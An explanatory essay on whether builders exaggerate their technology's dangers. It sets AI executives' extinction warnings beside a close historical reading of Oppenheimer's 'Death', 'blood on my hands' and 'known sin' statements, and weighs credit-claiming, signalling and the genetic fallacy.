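# Do the people who build a technology exaggerate its dangers? Oppenheimer, credit-claiming and how to judge a maker's warning

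## What the accusation says, and what would have to be shown

Scientists, engineers and companies sometimes warn the public about a technology they helped create. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, spoke about guilt and danger for years after 1945. Geneticists called for a halt to some of their own experiments in 1974, and since 2023 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies have told the public that AI might end human life. Such warnings carry some authority because builders know things that outsiders do not. But people have also long suspected that someone who calls his own invention terrible is letting everyone know how powerful it is and who made it.

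The position is odd in the case of AI, where developers warn that their own technology could cause human extinction. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before 2030 and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Critics answered that the companies were hyping their products.

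As Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, twentieth-century firms that faced bad scientific news about a key product usually spread doubt about the science, as the cigarette companies did from 1953. A maker that instead volunteers the bad news may be confessing, warning or advertising, or doing all three at once. An AI company can say little to escape suspicion. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), people who hear that today's AI will transform their lives wonder what the fuss is about, and people who hear that tomorrow's will be vastly stronger ask why the companies are racing to build it. Because suspicion would arise whatever the companies said, it doesn't help us tell a true warning from a false one.

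### Four claims in one accusation

The accusation often arrives as a single thought. Under the headline of Richard Seymour's article, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the summary begins with what AI insiders mean when they talk of extinction ("that their own work is maximally important") and by the next sentence the danger has become an "extinction fantasy". That is a long way to travel in two sentences. At least four separate claims lie along the route:

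1. The speaker gains from warning.
2. The speaker warns because of that gain.
3. The speaker exaggerates the danger, making harm sound likelier, larger or nearer than the speaker's evidence supports.
4. The danger is small.

Suppose an engineer who designed a dam tells the town below that it has a four in five chance of failing within ten years. Her firm sells repairs, and she admits in a letter that she would have kept quiet if not for the repair contract. Her own measurements support a chance of only one in five. She spoke up for money and exaggerated the danger, but a one in five chance of the dam failing is still a large risk to the town.

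The dam could even be in worse condition than she said, if it has a crack she never looked for. She exaggerates if she claims more than her evidence supports, but the danger depends on the dam itself. Purer motives wouldn't make her right either. An engineer with no firm and no contract, who lost her job for speaking up, could still be wrong to call a sound dam dangerous.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. To show gain, a critic has to compare what the speaker can expect after the warning with what silence or denial would have brought. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, noted that both companies sharpened their warnings as they headed for the stock market. The timing shows that they had investors to impress, but not that investors pay more for a frightening product than for a reassuring one. Critics also disagree about what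 the supposed gain is. Some critics cited by Axios think the companies want to invite regulation, which would favour the dominant firms. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, described another version in late 2024, in which executives talk about extinction to delay regulation. Both could be true of different firms or different rules, but a critic has to say which explanation applies.

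Motive is harder to show. The useful evidence concerns what the speaker would have said with nothing to gain, such as remarks made in private or before there was a product to sell. Coxon claimed that executives soften their language for the press and "express fear privately". If so, marketing is a poor explanation for the private fear, though this is one man's report. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, once suggested that Oppenheimer had disliked the hydrogen bomb because revolutionaries often dislike the next revolution, but he took it back almost at once. "How can you tell other people's motives, what they really are?" he asked in his interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project. "You can't." That is too strong, since conduct sometimes reveals motives, but it is a fair caution against inferring people's motives just from what they stood to gain.

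To show exaggeration, a critic must compare the speaker's exact words with the evidence the speaker had at the time. This is nearly impossible when the words are vague. Axios urged readers to take the September warnings seriously but admitted that nobody could validate them. Hubinger's figure is at least definite enough to argue with. The size of the danger has to be judged by what the technology can do, how it might fail and what would stop the failure from spreading, not by the speaker's shareholdings.

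Some critics keep the claims about gain, motive and danger separate. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of doom helps to sell AI, "intentional or not", and allows that the risks may be real. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts that the fear can be genuine but does not share it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, welcomed Coxon's posts for showing what people inside the companies think, but told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030.

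### Oppenheimer and the size of one's share

The best-known version of the accusation is about the atomic bomb. In 1943 Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, became director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which was part of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. He attended the first test, code-named Trinity, on July 16, 1945. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over a hundred thousand people. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Oppenheimer lobbied for international control of the new weapon, hoping to avert an arms race, but the United States wanted inspection in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By then Oppenheimer chaired the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy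 Commission, and he went on to oppose the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In 1954 the commission revoked his security clearance.

After Hiroshima, nobody needed Oppenheimer's word that the bomb was dangerous. The complaint against him was about his own role, and it survives in a remark that the quotation site Quotewise attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A person who does this exaggerates his share in the danger, but not necessarily the danger itself. Oppenheimer's most famous confession, which Time quoted soon after he published it, was that "the physicists have known sin", and he wrote in the same passage that the decisive physics had come "straight out of our laboratories and our journals". Whether or not a reader accepts those statements, they don't help in judging the odds of a nuclear war.

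Edward Teller, another physicist at Los Alamos and later the chief promoter of the hydrogen bomb, accepted the danger but objected to the claim of authorship, which shows that the two questions are separate. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled that his strongest feeling had been worry about what would happen when people used the weapon "in earnest". He then called a quotation from Oppenheimer an example of "the conceit of scientists", who in his view only find what is already there.

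How much a speaker contributed to a technology matters to someone deciding what to do about its dangers mainly because it suggests how much the speaker knows. A minor contributor who poses as the inventor may also exaggerate his knowledge.

Political scientists call the ordinary form of this behaviour credit-claiming. David Mayhew, who studied the US Congress, defined it as "acting so as to generate a belief" that one is personally responsible for something the government did and the audience wanted (quoted in Bitzer, 2021). Confession stretches the idea, because the speaker asks to be recognised as the author of something terrible, but both involve a wish to be seen as the person who made an important thing happen. That wish does not make the claim false. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, compared the claims that members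 of Congress made in social media posts and newsletters with their records, and found that members who claimed credit more often were more effective legislators. This finding may not apply to physicists, and a correlation across many members cannot show that any particular claim is true. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who talk up their part must have had a small one.

### Signals and cheap talk

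Listeners cannot know a builder's thoughts and usually cannot inspect the laboratory, so they have to infer what the builder knows from what the builder says and does. Economists call anything that supports such an inference a signal. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives three examples: the framed degree in a doctor's office, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic, and a telephone message from an old friend. Patients can put some trust in the degree because a doctor who forged one would face heavy penalties. The endorsement deserves a little weight because the manufacturer pays a fee for it and a bad product may damage the celebrity's reputation. Leaving a message takes almost no effort, and the friend can say anything in it.

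A costly signal is informative only if sending it would not be worthwhile for someone whose message was false. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, employers can observe education but not ability, and they can learn about ability from education only if able people find education easier to get than others do. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may be such a signal, because a man who thought the danger imaginary would lose more than he gained by giving up his job, unless he valued the attention more. Even a perfect signal of this kind would show only what Coxon believes, and he could be sincerely wrong.

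Most warnings are cheap talk, meaning statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such statements can still carry information. They imagine an employer with two jobs to fill, one demanding and one easy, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her assurances. In an intermediate case, she would like to seem somewhat abler than she is but dreads a job far beyond her, and the employer can then learn from rough statements about her ability but not from precise ones.

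A maker's warning usually falls in that middle ground. A company that can raise money because its product is powerful has a reason to talk up that power. But its employees would also die in the catastrophe they describe, so their interests overlap a good deal with the listener's.

### When the source of a claim matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without examining whether it is true, is the genetic fallacy. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Dowden, a senator accuses a president of ignoring signs of a coming crisis, and the president dismisses the charge as "politically motivated". Perhaps it was, but he has not said whether he ignored the signs. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* observes that a factory owner's studies showing legal levels of pollution may be sound even though the result suits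 the owner. The same mistake can also favour the speaker. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes a politician who takes a position on gun control even though it loses her campaign money. Voters may admire her courage, but it is not evidence that her position is correct.

Motives can still matter. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes argument from testimony. Anyone can test the reasons given in an argument without knowing who wrote them, but a listener who accepts testimony is relying on the speaker's word, so the speaker's honesty matters. Builders' warnings usually mix the two. "Systems that can improve themselves will be hard to control, for these reasons" is an argument. "I have seen the unreleased models and I am frightened" is testimony, and a listener may reasonably ask what the speaker stands to gain.

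Axios relied on testimony when it said it was reckless to ignore people who see models the public cannot. The reasoning is that insiders are afraid, and that the best explanation of their fear is something they have seen. Klement shows that a rival explanation is a legitimate reply to this kind of inference. If money or the mood of a close-knit workplace would explain the fear equally well, the fear is poor evidence of danger. But the reply only removes one reason to believe in the danger. Klement notes that wishful thinking and fortune-telling toys are unreliable without being reliably wrong. A listener who discards tainted testimony is left with whatever other evidence he had. The subtitle of Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* presents AI extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". That may be good history of how the idea spread, but evidence about AI is needed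 to show that AI won't kill us all.

To judge a maker's warning, it is best to start with what Oppenheimer said and in what year, before later retellings embellished it, and with how the colleagues who knew him took it. The next step is to consider what a maker can gain and lose by warning. A listener can then estimate how far the warning ought to change their mind, and test whether the motive explains it better than honest belief does. The last step is to set the speaker aside and check the warning against the facts, using the record of earlier alarms and denials in genetics, tobacco and oil as a rough guide to how often makers have been right.

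## First, establish what was said: Oppenheimer's statements from 1945 to the 1960s

Oppenheimer's reputation for warning the world about his own invention rests largely on three statements. He said that the words "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds" came to him as he watched the Trinity test. He told President Harry Truman that he had blood on his hands. And in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said that physicists had known sin. Admirers, who hear remorse in these statements, and detractors, who hear vanity, usually leave out the dates. To judge the statements, a reader needs to find the earliest record of each, whether the person who made that record was there, and the surrounding words.

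### "Now I am become Death"

Most people know the line "Now I am become death" from film. In 1965 NBC broadcast a documentary, *The Decision to Drop the Bomb*, in which Oppenheimer described the moments after the explosion. In the transcription on Atomic Archive's *J. Robert Oppenheimer "Now I am become death..."*, he recalls that a few people laughed, a few cried and most were silent. He then remembers the line from the Bhagavad-Gita, a Hindu scripture, in which the god Vishnu is trying to persuade a prince to do his duty. Vishnu takes on a many-armed form to impress the prince and says the line. "I suppose we all thought that one way or another," Oppenheimer adds. Wellerstein (2014), in *Oppenheimer and the Gita*, points out that this is the only recording of him saying it, and that it dates from twenty years after the test.

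The line had reached print earlier, though apparently not in 1945. *The Gita of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Hijiya, 2000) traces one common version, with "shatterer" instead of "destroyer", to Time magazine of November 8, 1948. A profile excerpted in Longreads' *A Profile of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), probably Lincoln Barnett's for Life magazine in October 1949, has a longer version, in which Oppenheimer thinks first of a verse about the radiance of a thousand suns and then of the verse about death. The profile's next lines include his remark that physicists have known sin, which he made more than two years after the test. So by 1949 a reader could already find two of the three sentences presented as parts of one scene.

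William Laurence, a New York Times reporter, interviewed Oppenheimer a few hours after the explosion and should have been the first to report the Gita line. In a book published in 1959, he wrote that he would never forget the "shattering impact" of the words. But Hijiya found no trace of them in Laurence's article of September 27, 1945, or in the book about the bomb that he published the following year. In the 1945 article, Oppenheimer called the explosion "terrifying" and "not entirely undepressing". It seems unlikely that a reporter who had heard the Gita line would have left it out twice. Perhaps Laurence read the line later and came to remember hearing it. The two phrases in his article are therefore better evidence of what Oppenheimer told people that day than anything in the later accounts.

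*What Did Oppenheimer Say After the First Atomic Test?* (Warnock, 2023) wrongly attributes the wording of the 1965 broadcast to the 1948 *Time* article, which makes the film version seem seventeen years older than it is.

Oppenheimer's brother Frank, who was at Trinity, recalled hearing only "It worked." Contingent Magazine notes that others present did not remember Oppenheimer reciting scripture. These accounts don't show that he made the story up, because he never claimed to have spoken the line aloud, and witnesses can't confirm or deny what he was thinking. In the interview *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960), he told the journalist Robert Cahn that the line "came to mind" when he saw the light. In 1965 he said that he had "remembered" it.

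Oppenheimer could plausibly have thought of the verse. He studied Sanskrit at Berkeley in 1933 with the scholar Arthur Ryder and kept a worn copy of the Gita on the shelf nearest his desk. He quoted from it at the Los Alamos memorial service for President Roosevelt in April 1945, three months before the test. It is harder to say whether he thought of that exact verse at that moment. His memory of the book was loose by 1960, when he told Cahn that the god's argument goes on for thirty chapters, although the Gita has eighteen.

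The setting of the verse matters to the suspicion that Oppenheimer was boasting. The Gita is part of the *Mahabharata*, an epic about princely cousins at war over a kingdom. Prince Arjuna sees relatives, friends and teachers in the enemy ranks and refuses to fight. His charioteer is the god Krishna in human form. (Krishna is an avatar of Vishnu, so Oppenheimer's slip over the name was minor.) In Hijiya's summary, Krishna makes three main arguments: Arjuna is a soldier, so it is his duty to fight; Krishna, not Arjuna, decides who will live and who will die; and faith in Krishna will save Arjuna's soul. Arjuna then asks to see the god's true form, which shines like a thousand suns, and Krishna tells him, in Ryder's translation, "Death am I, and my present task / Destruction." Most translators have "Time" where Ryder has "Death". Krishna then explains that the enemy captains will die even if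 Arjuna runs away, and that Arjuna should be the instrument of their deaths. Arjuna joins the battle.

The destroyer of worlds is the god, and Wellerstein argues that Oppenheimer's counterpart is Arjuna, a man who dislikes war and faces something so large that his own part in it seems tiny. Hijiya goes further and argues that Oppenheimer took a whole code of conduct from the Gita: a scientist's duty was to build the bomb, a statesman's was to decide about using it, and nobody could control the results. Hijiya admits that the evidence is circumstantial, since Oppenheimer never said that the book had decided anything for him. Wellerstein is not fully persuaded, and thinks this is a heavy philosophical explanation for what may have been ordinary inconsistency.

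Read this way, the line is close to a denial of authorship. Most viewers will still hear Oppenheimer calling himself Death, and one detail in the Cahn interview fits the sceptics' view because it links the verse to the thrill of power. Oppenheimer said he always remembered the verse because a student who read it with him at Berkeley had joked that it must be how a young man feels at the wheel of a powerful car. Nobody at Trinity seems to have heard him say the line, so any vanity lay in telling the story to journalists years later.

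### "Blood on my hands"

Oppenheimer met Truman in the Oval Office on October 25, 1945. Nobody recorded the conversation. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands*, by the historian Bill Black, compares seven accounts of it. Two come from Truman, in a memo he wrote to Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and a story he told the members of the new Atomic Energy Commission. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, wrote the story down in his journal that night. Acheson gave his version to the New York Times in 1969. Nuel Pharr Davis, Peter Michelmore and Peter Goodchild each included the scene in a biography without footnotes. The historian Paul Boyer relied on an interview with Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project in Chicago.

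| Date | Teller | In the room? | What Oppenheimer said | What Truman said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1946 | Truman, memo to Acheson | Yes | His hands "had blood on them" | Later, in the memo: a "cry baby" scientist |
| December 1946 | Truman, in Lilienthal's journal | Truman yes, Lilienthal no | "I have blood on my hands" | That the blood was on Truman's hands, not Oppenheimer's |
| 1968 | Davis, source unknown (he had interviewed Oppenheimer) | Unknown | "I feel we have blood on our hands" | "It'll all come out in the wash" |
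| 1969 | Michelmore, source unknown | Unknown | "I feel I have blood on my hands" | Offers a handkerchief: "Would you like to wipe them?" |
| 1969 | Acheson, New York Times | No, though he said he was | "I have blood on my hands" | Later: "He didn't set that bomb off. I did." |
| 1981 | Goodchild, source unknown | Unknown | "Mr President, I have blood on my hands" | Later: "all he did was make the bomb" |
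| 1985 | Boyer, from Lapp in 1982 | No | Some atomic scientists felt they had blood on their hands | Offers a handkerchief, then insults him to Acheson |

Several of the seven accounts probably go back to Acheson, who told the Times that he had accompanied Oppenheimer into the office. Truman's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, and in the 1946 memo Truman described the meeting to Acheson as if Acheson had not been there. Black suggests that Truman complained about Oppenheimer to Acheson some months later, and that Acheson, who told stories well and often, merged the two conversations. Goodchild and Boyer both include Acheson in the scene, so their versions are likely to be his story at second or third hand and add little to it as evidence.

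The memo and the journal are the best sources. Both were written within fourteen months of the meeting and rely on Truman, who was there. (Black's footnotes misprint the year of the memo as 1945, which would put it before the meeting; Hijiya gives the correct date, May 7, 1946.) But because the two accounts share a source, they can't confirm each other, and Truman was irritated when he wrote the memo. Oppenheimer had just sent him a letter opposing a plan to test atomic bombs on warships. He wrote that the test was unnecessary because any ship hit by an atomic bomb would sink, and that laboratory work would reveal more about radiation for less money. Truman forwarded the letter to Acheson with the "cry baby" remark. By December Truman was acting out the hand-wringing for the commissioners, and Lilienthal had heard the story before. The handkerchief is in neither account, and Black doubts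 that Truman ever took it out.

The pronoun matters most in judging whether Oppenheimer exaggerated his share. "I have blood on my hands" is a personal confession, while "We have blood on our hands" might include all the scientists, or the president as well. Davis and Boyer both give the plural. Of these writers, only Davis is known to have interviewed Oppenheimer, but he didn't say where he got the line. Black also notes that Oppenheimer liked to attribute his own worries to other people. In the letter about the warships, he presented his strongest objection as a "concern that has been expressed". He may have told Truman that some scientists felt they had blood on their hands, and Truman may have taken this as a personal confession.

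Truman's objection is clearer than the remark that provoked it. In the journal version, Truman said the blood was on his own hands and told Oppenheimer "to let me worry about that". Acheson remembered him saying, in rougher language, that Truman, not Oppenheimer, had set off the bomb. Truman had ordered the bombing, so he had good grounds for saying this. Black thinks Truman was really annoyed that Oppenheimer was taking the credit by assuming the guilt. That is possible, but it is Black's inference. In his memo, Truman mocked Oppenheimer for weeping but did not accuse him of self-importance.

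The version that spread online is Acheson's, translated into French and back. In 1970 Jean-Jacques Salomon, a French historian, translated the New York Times quotation for a footnote in his book *Science et Politique*. *History in Quotations* (2004) printed an English translation of Salomon's French, made by its editors or by somebody they copied. "That damn fool" became "that fucking cretin", although Salomon had printed the original English words beside his translation. "Sniveling" became "weepiness", and Truman's claim to have set the bomb off became a claim to have dropped it. Editors at Wikiquote discussed the passage in February 2021 and decided against including it. Two years later a historian tweeted it, and 1.7 million people saw the tweet. Most of those who responded seem to have admired Truman and winced at Oppenheimer.

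People rarely quote the part of the meeting that concerned danger. Oppenheimer had come to press for international control. Truman asked him when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, the only question of fact the two men are known to have discussed. Oppenheimer said he didn't know. Truman said "Never," but the Soviet Union tested a bomb less than four years later.

On November 2, eight days after the meeting, Oppenheimer gave a speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists in which he defended the work as inevitable (*Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, 1945). He said they had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity", and that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". He also called for new ways of governing atomic energy.

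### "The physicists have known sin"

The third sentence is the easiest to trace, because Oppenheimer wrote it down. It comes from a lecture he gave at MIT on November 25, 1947. *Technology Review* printed the lecture the following February, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted it in March as Oppenheimer's *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948). Warnock dates the sentence to ten years after the war because he took it from a 1955 book, *The Open Mind*.

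Oppenheimer spent much of the lecture on subjects other than the bomb. He described how quickly physics had recovered from the war and what physicists were learning about elementary particles. He hoped that some of scientists' habits, such as looking for their own mistakes, might be useful to other people. He brought up the bomb to explain why physicists had become so self-conscious. The war had left them with "a legacy of concern", he said. He thought the sense of responsibility was most acute among those who had worked on atomic weapons, "and surely nowhere has it been more prolix". He was teasing his colleagues, and presumably himself, for talking so much about their guilt.

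He then played down the bomb's role in the war, saying he thought most historians would agree that other inventions, notably radar, had done more to decide it. He said the bomb troubled physicists more than radar did because they had suggested, supported and largely achieved it, and because its use had dramatized "the inhumanity and evil of modern war". His sentence about sin comes immediately after this passage.

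A page later Oppenheimer set narrow limits on what physicists should do about it. He did not dispute that a scientist should take responsibility for the results of his work, but he thought this responsibility was in practice "very modest" and bound to be ineffective. At its worst, he said, it gave scientists an excuse to interfere in subjects they knew nothing about. He thought a scientist's true responsibility was to the "integrity and vigor of his science", but he called it "a tragic naivete" to suppose that meeting this responsibility guaranteed good uses for the results.

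Time simplified the speech, leaving out the word "prolix", the comparison with radar and the limits on responsibility, and introduced the rest as a frank admission of science's "sense of guilt". The full text supports either side less well than Time's version does. Oppenheimer did claim a large share in the bomb for physicists as a group, which was fair, since they had proposed and designed it. But he also ranked the bomb below radar, which he is unlikely to have done if he wanted to exaggerate its importance.

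Later writers say Oppenheimer explained that by "sin" he had meant pride. The 1947 passage moves straight from the evil of modern war to sin without mentioning pride, so the explanation is better evidence of how he later wanted people to understand the sentence than of what he meant at the time. An essayist in The New York Review of Books also found "awful pride" in the way Oppenheimer and his colleagues borrowed poetry to describe their feelings about the bomb.

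Another explanation, from a writer for The New Atlantis drawing on Ray Monk's biography, is that Oppenheimer's sense of sin came from the 1954 hearing over his security clearance, which forced him to face his own habits of dishonesty and manipulation. That may fit his late speeches, in which he urged people to look for evil in themselves before foreigners, but it can't explain a lecture he gave more than six years before the hearing.

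### What he regretted

Oppenheimer's guilt does not seem to have been the ordinary kind, because he said for the rest of his life that he did not regret helping to build the bomb. In August 1965 he told the New York Times Magazine, in an interview that Hijiya quotes, "I never regretted, and do not regret now," having done his part of the job. Warnock quotes him as saying in 1961 that he carried no weight on his conscience and that the use of scientific discoveries was a problem for governments, though Warnock gives no source. According to The New Atlantis, whenever people asked Oppenheimer about his role, he said he would do the same again but admitted that he felt uneasy about the consequences.

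In another interview of August 1965, broadcast nationally by CBS, Oppenheimer said that nobody who had played a meaningful part in the deaths of over 100,000 people could think of it "with ease". Jeffries Wyman, a friend since Harvard, visited him in the late 1950s and found him torn between guilt over the results of the bomb and satisfaction at having built it. Wyman thought he "was almost reveling" in the guilt. Oppenheimer hadn't mentioned the bomb at all when the two met some five years earlier and talked over old times.

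His first public response to Hiroshima showed no guilt either. Sam Cohen, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1983 book that Oppenheimer announced the bombing to the staff with his hands clasped over his head like a winning prizefighter. In Cohen's paraphrase, Oppenheimer's only regret was that the bomb had come too late to use against the Germans. Cohen wrote this 38 years later, so his account deserves some of the same caution as Acheson's. But on the day of the bombing, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, telephoned Oppenheimer and said that choosing him to direct Los Alamos was among the wisest things he had ever done. Oppenheimer replied, "I have my doubts," according to the transcript.

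Oppenheimer's fullest account in his own words is the interview he gave Cahn in February 1960 for a *Saturday Evening Post* article. *Robert Oppenheimer on the Manhattan Project*, from the American Institute of Physics, explains that no copy of the audio is known. The typescript only paraphrases Cahn's questions, though Oppenheimer's answers seem reasonably complete. It contains obvious slips, including a prince called "Argina". The interview is therefore good evidence of what Oppenheimer believed in 1960 but weaker evidence of what he felt in 1945. He himself warned Cahn that he might have forgotten much of what people said that morning.

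Oppenheimer had second thoughts about how the United States had used the bomb, though he neither apologised to Cahn for building it nor said that he had no regrets. He and the other scientific advisers had been "prisoners of the view" that Japan would not surrender without an invasion or something like it, he said, and he learned only much later that the Japanese had tried to negotiate through the Soviet government. If he had known in 1945 what he knew in 1960, he would have wanted a much more explicit warning and would have tried for a negotiated peace without the bomb. Failing that, one could have evacuated an industrial area and destroyed it as a demonstration. He thought the warning the Allies did give, in the Potsdam declaration of July 1945, had been far too vague, since nobody evacuated the target cities.

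Oppenheimer's memories of the test are mostly small and domestic. He phoned his secretary and asked her to tell his wife she could change the sheets, the couple's code for success. Near the base camp he found a turtle on its back, probably knocked over by the blast, and turned it the right way up. He told Cahn, "It just seemed we had done enough harm for one night."

### What he said about the danger

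Oppenheimer's three famous sentences are about who was responsible and how that responsibility felt. None of them includes an estimate of how likely a nuclear war was, when one might come or how many people it might kill, so they can't show that he exaggerated the danger. A critic who uses them to argue that he exaggerated his share of the responsibility still has to establish whether he said "I" or "we".

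A test of Oppenheimer as a forecaster should start with his actual warnings, which are in documents that people seldom quote. In a letter of August 26, 1945, he admitted to heavy misgivings and described a future full of promise as "yet only a stone's throw from despair". When he stepped down as director of Los Alamos that October, he warned of an arms race, and he gave similar testimony to a Senate committee the next day. In 1946 he published an essay supporting international control, and in 1949 he signed a report against the hydrogen bomb.

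If Oppenheimer exaggerated anything about the bomb, it may have been the good it would do. Driving back from the test, he and General Thomas Farrell told each other that there would be no more wars, and people at Los Alamos toasted to that for the next month or two. He told Cahn that a surprising number of the people involved had believed war would soon disappear. By 1960 he no longer predicted either good or bad outcomes. "The bottom may fall out of everything at any time," he said, but he added that not knowing was different from not hoping.

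## What Oppenheimer's colleagues thought he was doing

The best-known comment on Oppenheimer's guilt came from von Neumann, who had helped him build the bomb. The sociologist Thorpe (2006), in the biography *Oppenheimer*, quotes it as "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Quotewise has "confess" instead of "profess" and gives no source. This changes the meaning slightly, because people can profess guilt without feeling any. Neither version names Oppenheimer, but Thorpe applies the remark to him.

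Writers usually trace the remark to Stanislaw Ulam's memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1976). Ulam was well placed to hear it, since he wrote in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, that the two had been friends for 25 years. But the memoir came out nineteen years after von Neumann died, so the only source for the joke is probably one friend's memory. The joke is also undated, so it is hard to say which of Oppenheimer's statements provoked it.

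Von Neumann himself worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, and sat on the committee that recommended Japanese cities as targets. After the war he favoured building the hydrogen bomb. His remark was a guess about other people's motives, and we can only guess at his. With that record, he may well have found a colleague's public guilt tiresome because it implied that he should feel guilty too.

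### The man who took the asparagus

Ulam had the same complaint about credit. *Summing Up a Life in Numbers*, Gorenstein's 1976 review of the memoir, retells Ulam's account of the aftermath of Hiroshima, when Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence each seemed to be taking credit for the bomb. Lawrence ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley and had won a Nobel Prize for his work on particle accelerators. Ulam wrote that in a newspaper interview Lawrence "modestly admitted that he more than anyone else was ...". Oppenheimer was supposed to have said he felt he had become "the Prince of Darkness, the destroyer of Universes".

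This reminded Ulam of a story about a boarding house in Berlin before the war. At dinner, one man took most of the asparagus. Another boarder stood up shyly and said, "Excuse me, Mr. Goldberg, we also like asparagus!"

Lawrence's claim was plainly about his share. The line Ulam attributed to Oppenheimer doesn't mention a share, yet Ulam heard it as a bid for credit. He may have been reacting partly to somebody else's words. "The Prince of Darkness" is a name for the devil, and it doesn't appear in the verse as Oppenheimer recited it. Either a reporter changed the Hindu god to Satan or Ulam misremembered the line, and the change made the speaker sound both guiltier and grander.

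Ulam cared about credit too. Gorenstein complains of his "ego and need for recognition" and quotes him as saying that he perhaps liked a certain history of mathematics because it mentioned his work when he was only 28. But someone who cares about credit may be quick to notice when others take too much.

Oppenheimer may have exaggerated his share of the credit for the bomb, but that share was large. Thorpe (2023), in *The author of 'Oppenheimer'*, says that the bomb was the work of a vast scientific, industrial and military operation, not of one person. Scientists in it sometimes felt like cogs, yet Oppenheimer "sometimes seemed to encourage the idea that it was his personal creation". An article in Partisan Review (1981) credits him with joining theory to experiment in fields from nuclear physics to ballistics, and calls his range of skills "the essential glue that held the enterprise together".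 Even Ulam, who disliked his manner, told the historian Martin Sherwin in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that Oppenheimer was "incredible" at knowing what was going on in a laboratory of over a thousand people.

### The fathers of two bombs

A person can also claim credit while declining a title. In *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb* (2007), the historian Barton Bernstein compares Oppenheimer with Edward Teller, who disliked being called the father of the hydrogen bomb but wanted to be known for making the crucial breakthrough without Ulam. Bernstein suggests, though he admits this is speculation, that quibbling over the word "father" let Teller look modest while accepting the compliment and giving Ulam no credit. Oppenheimer often said that he didn't want to be known as the father of the atomic bomb, but he was also frequently proud of his part in it.

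Most scientists thought Ulam and Teller deserved joint credit for the hydrogen bomb, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Manhattan Project Unsung Hero*. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, joked that Ulam was the father, because he provided the seed, and Teller the mother, because he stayed with the child.

Ulam suspected Teller of using warnings to get his way. Sherwin had been asking him about Teller's complaints of excessive secrecy, which tended to come with an "on the other hand" about the Soviets. Ulam had just said he had "no proofs of anything", but he thought Teller felt that if he pointed out the dangers, his own projects "might be pushed more, or he might be given more influence". In a later interview with Richard Rhodes, Nuclear Museum's *Stanislaus Ulam’s Interview (1983)*, he was surer, and said that Teller was plainly influenced by the wish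 for a political career. Ulam had disputed credit with Teller for years, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

He also told Rhodes a story about Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first nuclear reactor. When Fermi was dying in 1954, he was annoyed by a new book that made Teller the hero of the hydrogen bomb. He told Ulam that Teller was coming to visit and joked that he would try to save Teller's soul. Ulam took this to mean that Fermi hoped to change Teller's attitude to publicity. The physicist Emilio Segrè had told Rhodes that Teller missed the point and thought Fermi was sympathising with him.

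If Ulam was right about Teller's warnings, anyone who accepted what Teller said about the Soviet threat had a reason to fund the weapon he wanted to build, whereas Oppenheimer's talk of guilt was not an argument for any new project of his. Teller and Lawrence also claimed a great deal of credit without professing guilt, which suggests that a physicist who simply wanted credit had easier ways of getting it.

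### Colleagues who felt guilty too

Oppenheimer was not unusual in talking about guilt, which makes von Neumann's joke less persuasive. Robert Wilson, who led one of the experimental divisions at Los Alamos, had called a meeting there to question the use of the bomb, and the bombings affected him badly. Freeman Dyson, an English physicist who had spent the war with Bomber Command and had no part in the Manhattan Project, arrived at Cornell University in 1947 and joined colleagues who had worked on it. A University of Sydney summary of his memoir describes their anguish. On most days, somebody brought up the morality of the bomb at lunch or over coffee.

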